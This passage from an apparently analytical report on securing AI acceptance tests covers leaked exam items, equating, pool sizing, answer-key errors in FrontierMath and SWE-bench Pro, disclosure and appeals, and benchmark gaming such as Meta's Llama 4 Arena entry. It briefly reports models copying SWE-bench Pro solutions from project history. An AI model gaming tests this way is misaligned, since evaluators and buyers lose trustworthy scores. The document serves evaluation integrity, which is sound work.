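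Boards also watch for items that become easier. Suppose 60% of 500 people answered an item correctly in its trial, and 75% of another 500 do so a year later, although the two groups did equally well on the other items. The 15-point rise has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it and the item has probably leaked. The board can retire it, as it does with items that have reached their limit or appeared online.

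### The GRE in 1994

The GRE is an entrance exam for American graduate schools. In 1994 ETS gave the paper version four times a year, with different questions each time. It also offered a new computerised version, which ran almost every day without a complete change of questions. Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent 20 employees to take the computerised test once each and remember what they could. Within a few weeks they had collected 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994).

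ETS suspended the computerised test for a week and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students. It also planned more item pools and hundreds of extra questions (*ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1995). Kaplan had shown its findings only to ETS, but ETS sued it anyway. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to do it again.

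ETS had expected adaptive selection to give students different questions. But its president, Nancy Cole, later testified that the tests Kaplan's employees took had overlapped heavily, and that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. (The testimony appears in FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, published by a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests.)

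The larger pools did not solve the problem permanently. GRE questions began appearing on Asian websites around 2002. ETS then spent four years and $12 million on a redesigned exam, but The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped* reports that ETS dropped the redesign because it could not provide enough seats and test centres.

### Reused SAT forms in Asia

The College Board, which owns the SAT, routinely reused test forms overseas after American students had taken them. Test-preparation companies in Asia exploited this (*How Asian Test Prep Companies Exposed the New SAT*, a Reuters investigation republished by NDTV). *College Board Scrutinized for Security Breaches on SAT Test in Asia* (Cavanagh, 2016) summarises the wider findings, including eight breaches since late 2013 and an internal assessment that half the SAT forms in stock were "compromised".

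In a letter to Reuters, the College Board (2016) explained how it responds to a leak:

- If it learns of the leak early enough, it sends a different form to the affected areas.
- If test day is close but few people have the stolen material, it may go ahead and look for cheating in the results afterwards.
- If the leak is widespread and it has no time to change the form, it cancels the sitting.

In January 2016, the College Board cancelled the SAT in China and Macau because someone was selling the version of the test to be used there. Students in Hong Kong still took the SAT because they had a different version.

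The College Board also moved some people registered for the March 2016 SAT to the May sitting. It suspected they were not taking the test to apply to college, and it already planned to publish the May form. An AI tester could copy this with little loss by giving a developer it distrusts a form it is about to retire, provided those items have not already leaked.

The next year the College Board cut the number of international test dates from six to four (CBS News' *College Board To Boost SAT Security To Combat Cheating*). It also planned to reuse fewer tests, but would not say whether it would stop reusing them overseas (THE Journal's *College Board Tightens SAT Security But Continues Using Old U.S. Tests Overseas*, 2017). In August 2018 students in the United States allegedly took a test that students in Asia had taken the previous autumn, after its questions had circulated online for weeks.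 The College Board did not confirm this. It had told Reuters that using each test only once could double the fee (Gewertz).

### The medical licensing exam and Nepal

Doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to qualify for a licence. In January 2024 the USMLE programme invalidated scores held by 832 medical graduates from Nepal, and the following month a federal judge refused to restore them while one graduate's lawsuit continued. MDedge's *Judge Won’t Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores* reports that the test centre in Nepal averaged 240 on the first part of the exam in 2022, while no other centre in the world averaged above 227. It also reports that candidates there answered unusually fast and that many gave the same wrong answers. Matching wrong answers are more suspicious than matching right ones, because people who know the subject will agree on the right answers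 anyway.

The number of candidates in Nepal also rose sharply in the months before new items entered the pool, which suggests that people with leaked questions were hurrying to use them. AI developers would have the same incentive, so a holder should not announce when it will replace its questions.

The programme told the affected graduates to take a validation exam if they wanted a valid score. In June 2026 USMLE announced a more general change, from testing on demand to testing on 45 days a year (USMLE, 2026). It wrote in *A Letter to the Medical Education Community* that people were already collecting and sharing questions and would probably do so more if nothing changed. After medical schools objected, it postponed the start from 2028 to January 2029.

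But fewer test dates do not prevent a leak before the exam. In 2026 India scrapped the results of its national medical entrance exam because of a leak, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Tight security as India holds exam retest after leak scandal* reports that 2.2 million students had to retake it in June. A holder needs a spare form ready, because otherwise a single leak can stop all testing until the holder writes another.

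### Equating an old form with a new one

An exam board's new form may be slightly harder or easier than the old one, and equating corrects for the difference. Suppose the old form of an AI test had a pass mark of 85%, and the holder runs several reference models on both forms. If the models average 70% on the old form and 66% on the new one, the new form appears to be 4 points harder, so the equivalent pass mark is about 81%.

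This calculation depends on a few assumptions:

- The reference models have not seen either form.
- Both forms test the same abilities in the same proportions.
- The holder runs the models with the same settings and tools both times.
- The gap is the same for systems near the pass mark as for the reference models.

The last assumption is doubtful here, because the reference models score well below 85%. Their error rate rose from 30% to 34%, a relative increase of about 13%. If a better system's error rate rises in the same proportion, from 15% on the old form to 17% on the new one, the pass mark should be 83%. The easiest remedy is to use reference models that score close to 85% on the old form.

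A holder also needs enough reference models. If five models' scores drop by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points, the average drop is 4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 6. The right pass mark could therefore be anywhere from 79% to 83%. Using more models would narrow this range, provided they were not all variants of the same model.

Exam boards can't easily give the same people both forms, because people get tired and learn from the first one. Instead, they often include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both forms. If this year's candidates do better on the anchor items than last year's, the board concludes that they are more able and allows for this when it compares the forms. But if the anchor items have leaked, the candidates look more able than they are. The new form then seems harder than it is, and the board sets the pass mark too low.

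AI testing has an advantage here because a frozen (unchanged) model can take both forms without fatigue, and nothing carries over from the first form if the holder starts the model afresh. The holder should use open-weight models on its own computers. Running the new form on a commercial model would send the questions to its developer before their first official use, and the developer might change or withdraw the model before the next rotation.

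A leak can still spoil the comparison. Suppose the two forms are equally hard and the reference models would score 66% on both, but they score 70% on the old form because they trained on leaked questions from it. The new form would then look harder than the old one, and the holder would lower the pass mark to 81% when it should have stayed the same. A leak of the new form would make the pass mark too high.

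These errors can add up if the holder compares each new form only with the previous one. Four rotations that each make the test 1 point too lenient would lower an 85% standard to 81%. To prevent this, the holder can keep one early form that it runs only on its own machines, and compare every later form with that one. It can also choose reference models whose training ended before anyone wrote the questions, but these models are older and may score too far below the pass mark to be a good guide.

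### How many new items a holder needs

Suppose a holder has 3,000 items, puts 300 in each form and allows three uses per item. The pool then provides 3,000 × 3 = 9,000 uses, enough for 30 test sittings. Six sittings a quarter take up 1,800 uses, which is equivalent to 600 items. The holder therefore has to add 600 items a quarter to keep the pool at the same size, or it will run out after five quarters. The limit on uses makes a large difference:

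| Uses allowed per item | Sittings from 3,000 items | Items used up per quarter | Time until the pool runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,800 | 5 months |
| 2 | 20 | 900 | 10 months |
| 3 | 30 | 600 | 15 months |
| 6 | 60 | 300 | 30 months |

The holder has to write more items than it needs, because some will fail their trials. If 25% fail, it has to draft 800 items to get 600 usable ones. In a test like Aidoc's, where three radiologists read every scan, 600 new scans would take 1,800 expert readings every three months.

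Collecting items from real work can be cheaper, but most of the material may be unusable. *RealClawBench* (2026) turns recorded sessions between software developers and AI agents into test tasks. Its procedure produced 512 automatically scorable cases from a later batch of 11,638 sessions, and the final selection kept 34 of them. At that rate, 600 items would require about 205,000 sessions. A holder that also accepted the scorable cases left out of the final selection would need about 13,600.

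A large pool also limits the damage from a leak. Suppose one form of 300 items leaks and the holder doesn't notice. The next form, drawn at random from all 3,000, will contain about 30 leaked items. A system that normally gets 80% right but answers every leaked item correctly will score about 82%. If 70% of the pool had leaked, as in the GRE case, it would score about 94%.

A holder can use the same pool for more tests if it records which developers have seen each item. With 3,000 items, it can test one developer ten times without repeating a question and still use the same items for other developers. This doesn't help if developers share contractors or train on outputs from each other's models, so the overall limit on uses still matters.

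### Where the comparison with exams fails

Truong and colleagues argue that AI tests need even more secrecy than the SAT, partly because people have limited memories and are unlikely to spread the questions widely. Their conclusion is right, but the GRE and USMLE cases show that people can spread many questions when they work together. Copying an AI test takes less effort. Kaplan needed 20 people to collect most of the GRE, while a developer that logs its traffic can record an entire test form, word for word, the first time its model takes it.

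A leaked exam question helps only the people who study it. If a developer trains a model on a leaked question, every copy of the model has the advantage, and every buyer who relies on the test gets the same misleading score. The developer can also reuse the question for its next model, whereas a student who passes usually has no further use for it. A large AI company can pay specialists to work out the answers, which few students could afford.

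For AI tests, it therefore makes more sense to limit exposure by the number of developers that have received an item than by the percentage. A 20% limit protects an exam with 100,000 candidates because most of them will never see a given item or meet someone who has. If only 20 developers submit systems to an AI test, the same limit lets four of them see the item, and each may keep a perfect copy.

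Adaptive testing is also a poor choice when few candidates sit the test. Han warns that a test with fewer than 100 candidates a year may never build up a usable item bank, and the holder in the example above has only 24 sittings a year. He also notes that when the result is just pass or fail, a fixed form can be more efficient than an adaptive test if its questions are chosen to be most informative near the pass mark.

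Monitoring is harder too. If 12 of 20 models solve an item one year and 15 of 20 solve it the next, the rise is the same 15 points as in the exam example, but its standard error is about 15 points instead of 2.9. The rise may also be due to the new models being better. Matching wrong answers are weaker evidence of cheating, since models from different companies train on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes for that reason alone.

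An AI tester with a suspicious result can run the same frozen model on a new form of the test the same day, whereas the USMLE programme had to invalidate hundreds of scores and ask people to take another exam months or years after the first.

### AI benchmarks that refresh their questions

Some AI benchmarks already rotate their questions. LiveBench takes material from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims that a model is the best available, reports that LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, so the whole set changes in about six months. Just after an update, the six monthly batches are between zero and five months old. If the questions were public from the start, a model whose training data ends three months before the test could have been trained on about half of them.

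Replacing questions also doesn't prevent the other ways of raising a score. Cruz and Aji point out that refreshed benchmarks don't require developers to commit to a fixed system in advance or test every system under the same conditions.

The evidence on whether refreshing a test set changes the results is mixed, and much of it comes from time-series forecasting, where models predict things like electricity demand. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) regenerated three sets of forecasting tests ten times, with different random changes to the data. The models' average scores barely moved, with a standard deviation of less than 0.6% of the mean on one measure and about 2% on the other. The rankings were identical every time on two of the sets and nearly identical on the third.

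*LiveHouse-TS* (2026) found much less stability when it tested twelve forecasting models on newly arriving data. Over four weekly updates, four different models ranked first, and several in the middle also swapped positions. The paper takes this as evidence that testing has to be continuous. That may be right, but models with similar scores can also change places by chance.

The difference most likely arises because random changes to old data produce tests of similar difficulty, while one week of real events can be harder to predict than another. Automatic variation is therefore attractive for an acceptance test, because the pass mark should need little adjustment. But a developer that knows how the items are varied can generate its own practice items, and practising on similar items can raise scores on unseen ones, as it did for Olmo 3. Fresh real-world data is harder to prepare for, but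 the holder has to equate the forms each time.

*LiveSearch* (2026) keeps its financial questions fixed and updates the answers. Each question is stored as a small program that looks up the current answer in professional financial data. Over three consecutive days, the correct answer changed for 70% of the questions, so most memorised answers would soon be wrong. Overall accuracy could stay flat while models began to get some questions right and others wrong, so a holder that looks only at the total would miss changes that matter if some questions are more important than others. The method works only for facts that change and that a computer can look up, so it would not help with a test like Aidoc's.

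Even without a leak, a test can become too easy to separate the best models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, chose questions on which the models available on August 24, 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. Seven weeks later, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6%. Another 57 scored below the range, so the test still separated most models well.

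The benchmark's makers publish the difficulty of every item so that anyone can select a harder set as models improve. This helps a leaderboard tell the best models apart, but a licensing test has a different purpose. If a regulator chose harder questions every few months and kept the pass mark at 85%, it would be raising the standard each time, perhaps without meaning to. It should equate each new form with the original, and raise the standard only if it has decided that systems need to be better.

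## Errors in secret test sets, disclosure and appeals

Each new version of the test also needs a new answer key, and some of the answers will probably be wrong. If the test is secret, only the holder's staff and reviewers can notice these errors, and a developer whose system fails may never learn that they caused the failure.

A few errors in the answer key can change an acceptance decision. Suppose a test has 300 items and a pass mark of 85%, and a system answers 88% of such questions correctly. With a perfect answer key, the system would pass about 95% of the time. If 15 of the items are faulty and the system is marked wrong on them whatever it answers, its average score drops to 83.6%, and it would pass only about 25% of the time.

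### The FrontierMath correction

Epoch AI checked its FrontierMath problems more carefully than most test makers do. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Epoch offered rewards for finding errors. At the launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the test. The grading program had an error in one case, so Epoch regraded the models' stored answers. The question itself was wrong in the other case, so Epoch fixed it and reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

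A much larger correction followed. On May 11, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but had people check them before it published new scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the outcome on June 12:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
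| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Epoch's notices don't explain how the AI review worked. A typical method is to have a strong model solve each problem several times and send a specialist any problem where its answer keeps differing from the answer key. This would have been useless in 2024, when no model Epoch tested could solve more than 2% of the problems, so a wrong key looked the same as a hard problem.

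If the 2024 sample was typical of the whole set, the second reviewers caught only about one faulty problem in eight. They may also have used a narrower definition of an error. A holder that publishes an error rate should explain how it looked for errors, because a low rate may only mean the reviewers missed most of them.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Digital Applied, a consultancy, reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and attributes most of the increase to the corrected problems.

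That is barely possible. A score of 35% on the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4 is 17 correct answers. Suppose GPT-5.5 failed all 19 faulty problems at first, then solved all 12 that Epoch corrected and did the same as before on the rest. It would then have 29 right out of 41, or 71%. So some of the rise probably came from luck or different test settings, especially as the two figures come from different times.

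The ranking of models stayed stable, so the errors did little harm to anyone using FrontierMath to compare them. The errors would have mattered far more if a regulator had used the benchmark with a fixed pass mark. If correct answers to every faulty problem had been marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored 58%.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

After its audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026, the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

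OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the hidden tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

- AI agents inspected each project's code, ran the tests and studied why models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
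- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before they looked at the pipeline's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some hidden tests check for details that the instructions never mention, and others are so weak that an incomplete solution passes. In one task, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two. The true share may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

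Top models were already scoring 80.3% on the public tasks. If the engineers were right, and if correct solutions failed on every broken task except those with weak tests, no model could have scored above about 75%. The best models must therefore have met some requirements that the instructions left out or contradicted, perhaps by guessing well or remembering the original code. Some models had also copied the solution from the project's record of past changes, which is why the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

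OpenAI had an interest in discrediting SWE-bench Pro. Its coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on that test, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook one of Anthropic's agents.

But outsiders could check the tasks, and some had already found the same kinds of fault. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude. It found that many of the hidden tests barely checked the required feature. One test required a wrong answer because the original programmers had made a mistake and fixed it only later. A commenter who audited the whole public set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This agreement makes OpenAI's conclusion credible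 despite its interest in the result.

Nobody outside Scale AI can easily check its 1,134 private tasks in the same way. Most of them mirror the public tasks, so they probably have similar faults. At a rate of 30%, about 340 of the private tasks would be broken.

### Errors that outsiders miss, and errors in the design

Publishing a test does not guarantee that anyone will find its errors or correct them. GSM8K was published in 2021, but the corrected version that Cruz and Aji cite dates from 2025. The commenter who audited SWE-bench Pro reported the faults to its maintainers and got no reply.

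A test can also measure the wrong thing, even if its answer key is perfect. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and would have rejected many that had passed the automated tests. Their reasons could include poor code quality or damage to other parts of the program. METR could make this comparison because the tasks and projects were public.

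Outsiders can find some design errors in a test without seeing its questions. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI systems treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently when only the name changes, corrects one such error from an earlier draft. The draft measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six groups of names, and treated it as evidence of substantial bias because it was about 2.4 times the gap between two repeated runs. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is typically about 2.25 times the gap between two, so nearly all of the apparent bias could be chance. Anyone who knows the scoring formula and some statistics can spot this mistake, which is a good reason to publish scoring rules even if the questions stay secret.

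### New York's disclosure law

American exam companies faced a similar dispute over secrecy in 1979, when New York passed a law on admissions tests. From January 1980, companies had to file the questions and answers with the state after each test. Students could ask for the questions, the correct answers and their own answers. The companies also had to disclose their research on how well the tests worked.

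The companies predicted that they would have to write far more questions, charge higher fees and offer fewer test dates. Some threatened to leave the state. The Association of American Medical Colleges sued, arguing that disclosure violated the copyright in its questions, and in 1980 a federal judge temporarily stopped New York from enforcing the law against the association's entrance exam. But the SAT stayed in New York, and the College Board soon extended disclosure to students in other states.

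In 1981 a Florida student, Daniel Lowen, showed that the answer key was wrong for a question on the PSAT, a related exam used to award scholarships. The question described two pyramids, one with four triangular faces and the other with four triangular faces and a square base. All the triangles were equilateral and the same size. Students had to work out how many faces the new solid would have if the pyramids were glued together along one triangle.

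The test makers' answer was seven, because the pyramids have nine faces between them and the glue hides two. But two pairs of the remaining triangles each form a single flat face, so the right answer is five. The test makers raised the scores of about 240,000 students. Trial data might not reveal such a mistake, because strong students can make it too.

New York's approach keeps questions secret until the test and opens them to scrutiny afterwards. It suits an exam with hundreds of thousands of paying candidates, who can share the cost of new questions. Replacing every question after each sitting would be much harder for an AI test with 24 sittings a year. Even the College Board did not disclose every form, and it kept reusing some overseas, which led to the leaks described earlier.

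### What each party can fairly ask to see

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED) for an international network of government testers, recommends as much openness as possible but allows separate levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. Evaluators should always state what the test was for, how it worked, which version of the system they tested, how uncertain the results are and any conflicts of interest. They can withhold questions that might end up in training data. They can also withhold dangerous material and instead describe how they made and checked the questions, perhaps with artificial examples.

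ISED's guidance doesn't cover appeals or treat buyers as a separate group. For an acceptance decision, a reasonable division would be:

| Who is asking | What they should be able to see | What the holder can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that failed | Its score, the pass mark, broad results by topic, a record of technical failures, and similar questions that the holder has retired | Live questions and answers |
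| A buyer | The score and its margin of error, the exact version tested, the number of attempts, and how the test cases compare with the buyer's own | Live questions and the developer's trade secrets |
| The public | The test's purpose and design, who owns, holds and pays for it, the pass mark, the results, and a list of corrected errors | Live questions and anything that would help an attacker |

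The margin of error can matter as much as the score. In an example from ISED, a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A buyer who needs 85% cannot tell from this result whether the model is good enough.

The hardest choice is how much to tell a developer that failed. Reporting only "fail" keeps the test most secure, but a company that has lost a licence then can't tell whether its system is poor or the test is faulty. Giving broad results by topic seems a fair compromise if the holder uses new questions for the next attempt.

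### Checking a secret test without publishing it

A holder can register sealed fingerprints of the test questions before testing starts, so that it cannot swap questions unnoticed. Morla and colleagues publish a file of fingerprints for the private part of AgentFairBench, with one for each item and another for the whole file. The file also lists the number of items, the mix of topics and difficulty, and the rules for writing items.

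Separate fingerprints also help in a dispute, because the holder can show a reviewer a single item and the reviewer can confirm that it belongs to the original test. However, if the items follow a predictable template, an outsider could guess questions and check their fingerprints against the published ones. The holder can prevent this by adding a long random string to each item before fingerprinting it.

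Morla and colleagues' file also shows that the holder has not changed its description of the mix of items, but it does not let outsiders confirm the mix itself, although they argue that it does. Someone still has to read the items to check that the description is true and the questions are sound. For AgentFairBench, one specialist in each field did this check, and the specialists agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels.

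An outside auditor can read a random sample, as *TRUCE* proposes, and publish the error rate. If the auditor finds errors in 3 of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is roughly 1% to 9%, assuming the auditor catches every error. The FrontierMath reviews show that this assumption can be very unsafe. The holder can test it by adding 20 deliberate errors to the sample. If the auditor finds 10 of them, real errors are probably about twice as common as the auditor found, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

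AI can make these audits cheaper, as it did for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. But a reviewing model usually needs the answer key as well as the questions, so using a commercial model could expose more of the test set than ordinary testing does. A holder should run an open-weight model on its own computers, if one is good enough at the subject.

Releasing retired items gives many more people a chance to find errors. If the holder picks the items at random, their error rate also helps estimate how many errors remain in the live test. But developers can train on released items, and Olmo 3 improved on unseen questions after training on others from the same set. Medical images also raise privacy problems, so the holder may have to limit access to approved researchers.

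### The LLM Olympiad

Cruz and Aji's LLM Olympiad, a sealed test named after the international mathematics contests, combines several of these checks. Outside experts submit tasks, and a small committee selects and edits them. Developers know the rules and limits in advance, but not the tasks or even their types. The organisers publish the tasks and the scoring code two to four weeks after the results, so anyone can look for mistakes.

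Where possible, the proposal would have separate groups write the tasks, run the tests and report the results. Task writers could not enter systems in the same round. A first event would have 5 to 10 tasks, each with 100 to 500 questions. The stages with stated lengths total 15 to 22 weeks, which is manageable for a yearly contest but slow for a company waiting to release a product.

Nobody has tried the full proposal yet. Its main weakness for an acceptance test is that public scrutiny starts only after the results. A regulator could reduce this problem by making its decision provisional until outsiders have had time to examine the questions.

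### Appeals and retests

An appeal can challenge three different things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

- The test did not run properly. The connection errors in Epoch's test of Grok 4 are an example. A detailed log can usually settle this without revealing any questions.
- Some items or answers are wrong. An independent specialist has to read them.
- The test does not measure what the decision requires. The developer can argue this from the published design, preferably before it takes the test.

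A developer can hardly dispute specific items it has never seen, so the holder could give an independent specialist every item the system got wrong. On a 300-item test with a score of 84%, that means 48 items. The specialist should answer each one before looking at the key, because they are more likely to accept a plausible wrong answer in the key than to arrive at it themselves.

Checking only those items would bias the corrections, since the specialist would find errors that hurt the developer but none that helped it. The specialist should also check a sample of the items that the system got right. When the holder corrects an item, it should rescore every system that took it, including those that passed. For scoring bugs, Cruz and Aji similarly recommend that the organisers disclose the bug, fix it and rerun all entries. In January, Epoch skipped models that had scored 10% or less on Tier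 4. That is a sensible way to save work on a leaderboard, but it is hard to justify when the results decide whether each system is approved.

If the faults were serious, the holder should cancel the result and test the same frozen system on a new form. A developer whose appeal fails might still want a retest. On a 300-item test with a pass mark of 85%, a system with a true success rate of 82% has about a 10% chance of passing. A second independent attempt raises its chance of passing at least once to about 19%. If the holder instead always tests the system on both forms and combines the results, its chance of passing is about 3%.

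## Gaming that remains when the questions are secret

A developer can get a score its system doesn't deserve without seeing any of the questions. It usually knows what the test covers and how the holder scores it. It also chooses which system to submit and can sometimes choose the test.

### Training on imitations

If the specification is published, a developer can pay people or prompt a model to write thousands of similar questions, then train the system on them. This is legitimate unless the system mainly learns the style of the test, as Olmo 3 seems to have done in Spiesberger's experiment.

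*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies this practice under the name "benchmaxxing". In its model, each developer has a system of unknown quality and can put resources into improvements that raise only the system's benchmark score. Suppose the pass mark is 85%, and two systems would score 83% and 80% on quality alone. If the second developer adds 5 points in this way, the worse system passes and the better one fails.

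The closest documented example involves an experimental model rather than a product. Singh and colleagues more than doubled its win rate on a test related to Chatbot Arena by training it largely on Arena data.

Some evidence also suggests that such tuning has little effect overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks for which leading laboratories had published scores with ten for which they had not. Models looked only 0.12 units more capable on the first group, on the paper's own scale, and the difference was not statistically significant. But a published score is a rough sign of tuning, and an average over many models could hide one developer that tuned heavily.

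### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in Chatbot Arena. The version people could download was different. LMArena, which runs the site, described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that users had voted on. In them, Meta's Llama 4 entry consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Because style can win votes, Meta did not need to know any of the questions in advance, and most of them did not exist until a user typed them.

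LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This case involved both tuning for the scoring method and submitting a special version, but the public results do not show how many places each added.

Meta said in its defence that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry experimental. But Meta had not made clear that the score didn't apply to the model it was giving away. LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer, and changed its own policies.

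A fingerprint check like the one Schnabl and colleagues designed would close most of this gap for an acceptance test. The holder should also record the settings, because the same model may do better with more reasoning time. Tuning for the scoring method is harder to stop. OpenAI's length adjustment on HealthBench removes one reward for style, but a human or AI judge may have other preferences that nobody has measured.

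### Choosing the test

A developer can also submit different systems to different tests. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reproduces the remarks). Suppose one model scores 90% in mathematics and 70% in programming, and another scores the reverse. If the developer reports 90% for both, a buyer cannot get both scores from either model. LeCun was leaving Meta to found a company and openly criticized it, so his account is not neutral, but it fits what happened on Chatbot Arena.

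Apart from the chance of a lucky pass, if several validators offer a certificate, a developer can choose the one whose questions suit its system. Outsiders can find it hard to tell this from a sensible choice. For example, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro after its own coding agent had done badly on it, but the test was also faulty.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that a model's rank on a preference leaderboard can move by several places depending on which other models take part. A fixed pass mark avoids this problem because the decision does not depend on the other models.

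### When randomness in a test helps

Theorists have modeled these problems as a game in which the tester announces a rule and the people being tested respond to it. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) ask when the tester should let chance decide some cases.

In one of their examples, true scores run from 1 to 100 and everyone at 50 or above deserves to pass. Raising a score by one point through gaming costs a third of what a pass is worth. With a fixed pass mark of 50, people at 48 and 49 would find it worthwhile to game their way in. A pass mark of 52 keeps them out, but people at 50 and 51 now have to game the test to get the pass they deserve. A random rule avoids this waste:

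| True score | Deserves to pass | With a fixed mark of 52 | With a random rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 or lower | No | Fails | Fails |
| 49 | No | Fails | Passes a third of the time |
| 50 | Yes | Adds 2 points by gaming and passes | Passes two-thirds of the time |
| 51 | Yes | Adds 1 point by gaming and passes | Passes |
| 52 or higher | Yes | Passes | Passes |

Under the random rule, each extra point adds at most a third to the chance of passing, which is worth no more than the effort it takes, so nobody games the test. With one person at each score, the random rule produces two-thirds of a wrong decision on average, while the fixed mark produces none but wastes effort worth one pass. If a wrong decision counts as much as a pass is worth, the random rule is better. Braverman and Garg prove that the best balance of accuracy and wasted effort requires randomness, and they give other examples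 in which randomness also improves accuracy.

The result assumes that gaming changes nothing about a system's real quality, that there is only one score to game, and that everyone knows the odds. It also assumes that the tester keeps its word. Once nobody is gaming, the tester can see exactly who deserves to pass and will be tempted to go back to a fixed mark of 50. Developers who expect that will start gaming again.

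Retakes would undermine the rule too, since a system at 49 would have about a 70% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

Braverman and Garg suggest noisier measurements as an alternative, because a tester that never had the exact score cannot go back on its promise. Truong and colleagues connect the theory to AI tests whose hidden questions change, so the same model may score differently each time. A regulator would struggle to defend a deliberate lottery for licences, and could probably justify no more randomness than comes from drawing the questions.

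### When hiding the weights helps

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) considers a different kind of secrecy, in which people know what the test covers but not how much each part counts. The paper traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the questions.

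Suppose a test has two parts, cybersecurity and biology, and a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between them. Each unit earns one point in its part. If the developer knows that cybersecurity counts for 80% of the total, it earns 8 points by putting all its effort there and 5 by splitting it equally. If the tester instead announces that a coin toss will decide which part counts for 80%, putting everything into cybersecurity earns either 8 points or 2, while an equal split always earns 5. Both average 5 points, so a developer that dislikes risk will split its effort.

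In the full model, one part is easier for the developer, and only the developer knows which. Hiding the weights then has to overcome its wish to do the easy part. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better in any of these cases:

- The developer has no private knowledge about which part is easier.
- It does not mind risk enough to work on both parts.
- The tester does not need the two kinds of effort to be balanced.

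Hidden weights work better when, for example, the developer only slightly prefers one part, or when it strongly dislikes risk and the measurements contain little noise. Even then, they add a cost, because people want to be paid for bearing risk.

Ederer and colleagues assume that rewards rise steadily with the score, which isn't the case when there is a pass mark. In the example, a developer that splits its effort always passes if the pass mark is 5 and always fails if it is 6. With a pass mark of 6, a developer that puts all its effort into cybersecurity passes half the time, so hidden weights would encourage developers to gamble on one area, which they are meant to discourage.

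For most acceptance decisions, it seems simpler to publish a separate minimum for each part of the test. Aidoc had to reach its AUC target for each of the eleven conditions, so a strong result on appendicitis could not make up for a poor one on injured spleens. China's 90% mark covers all 31 risks together, which allows a high score on one risk to offset a low score on another.

### When openness helps

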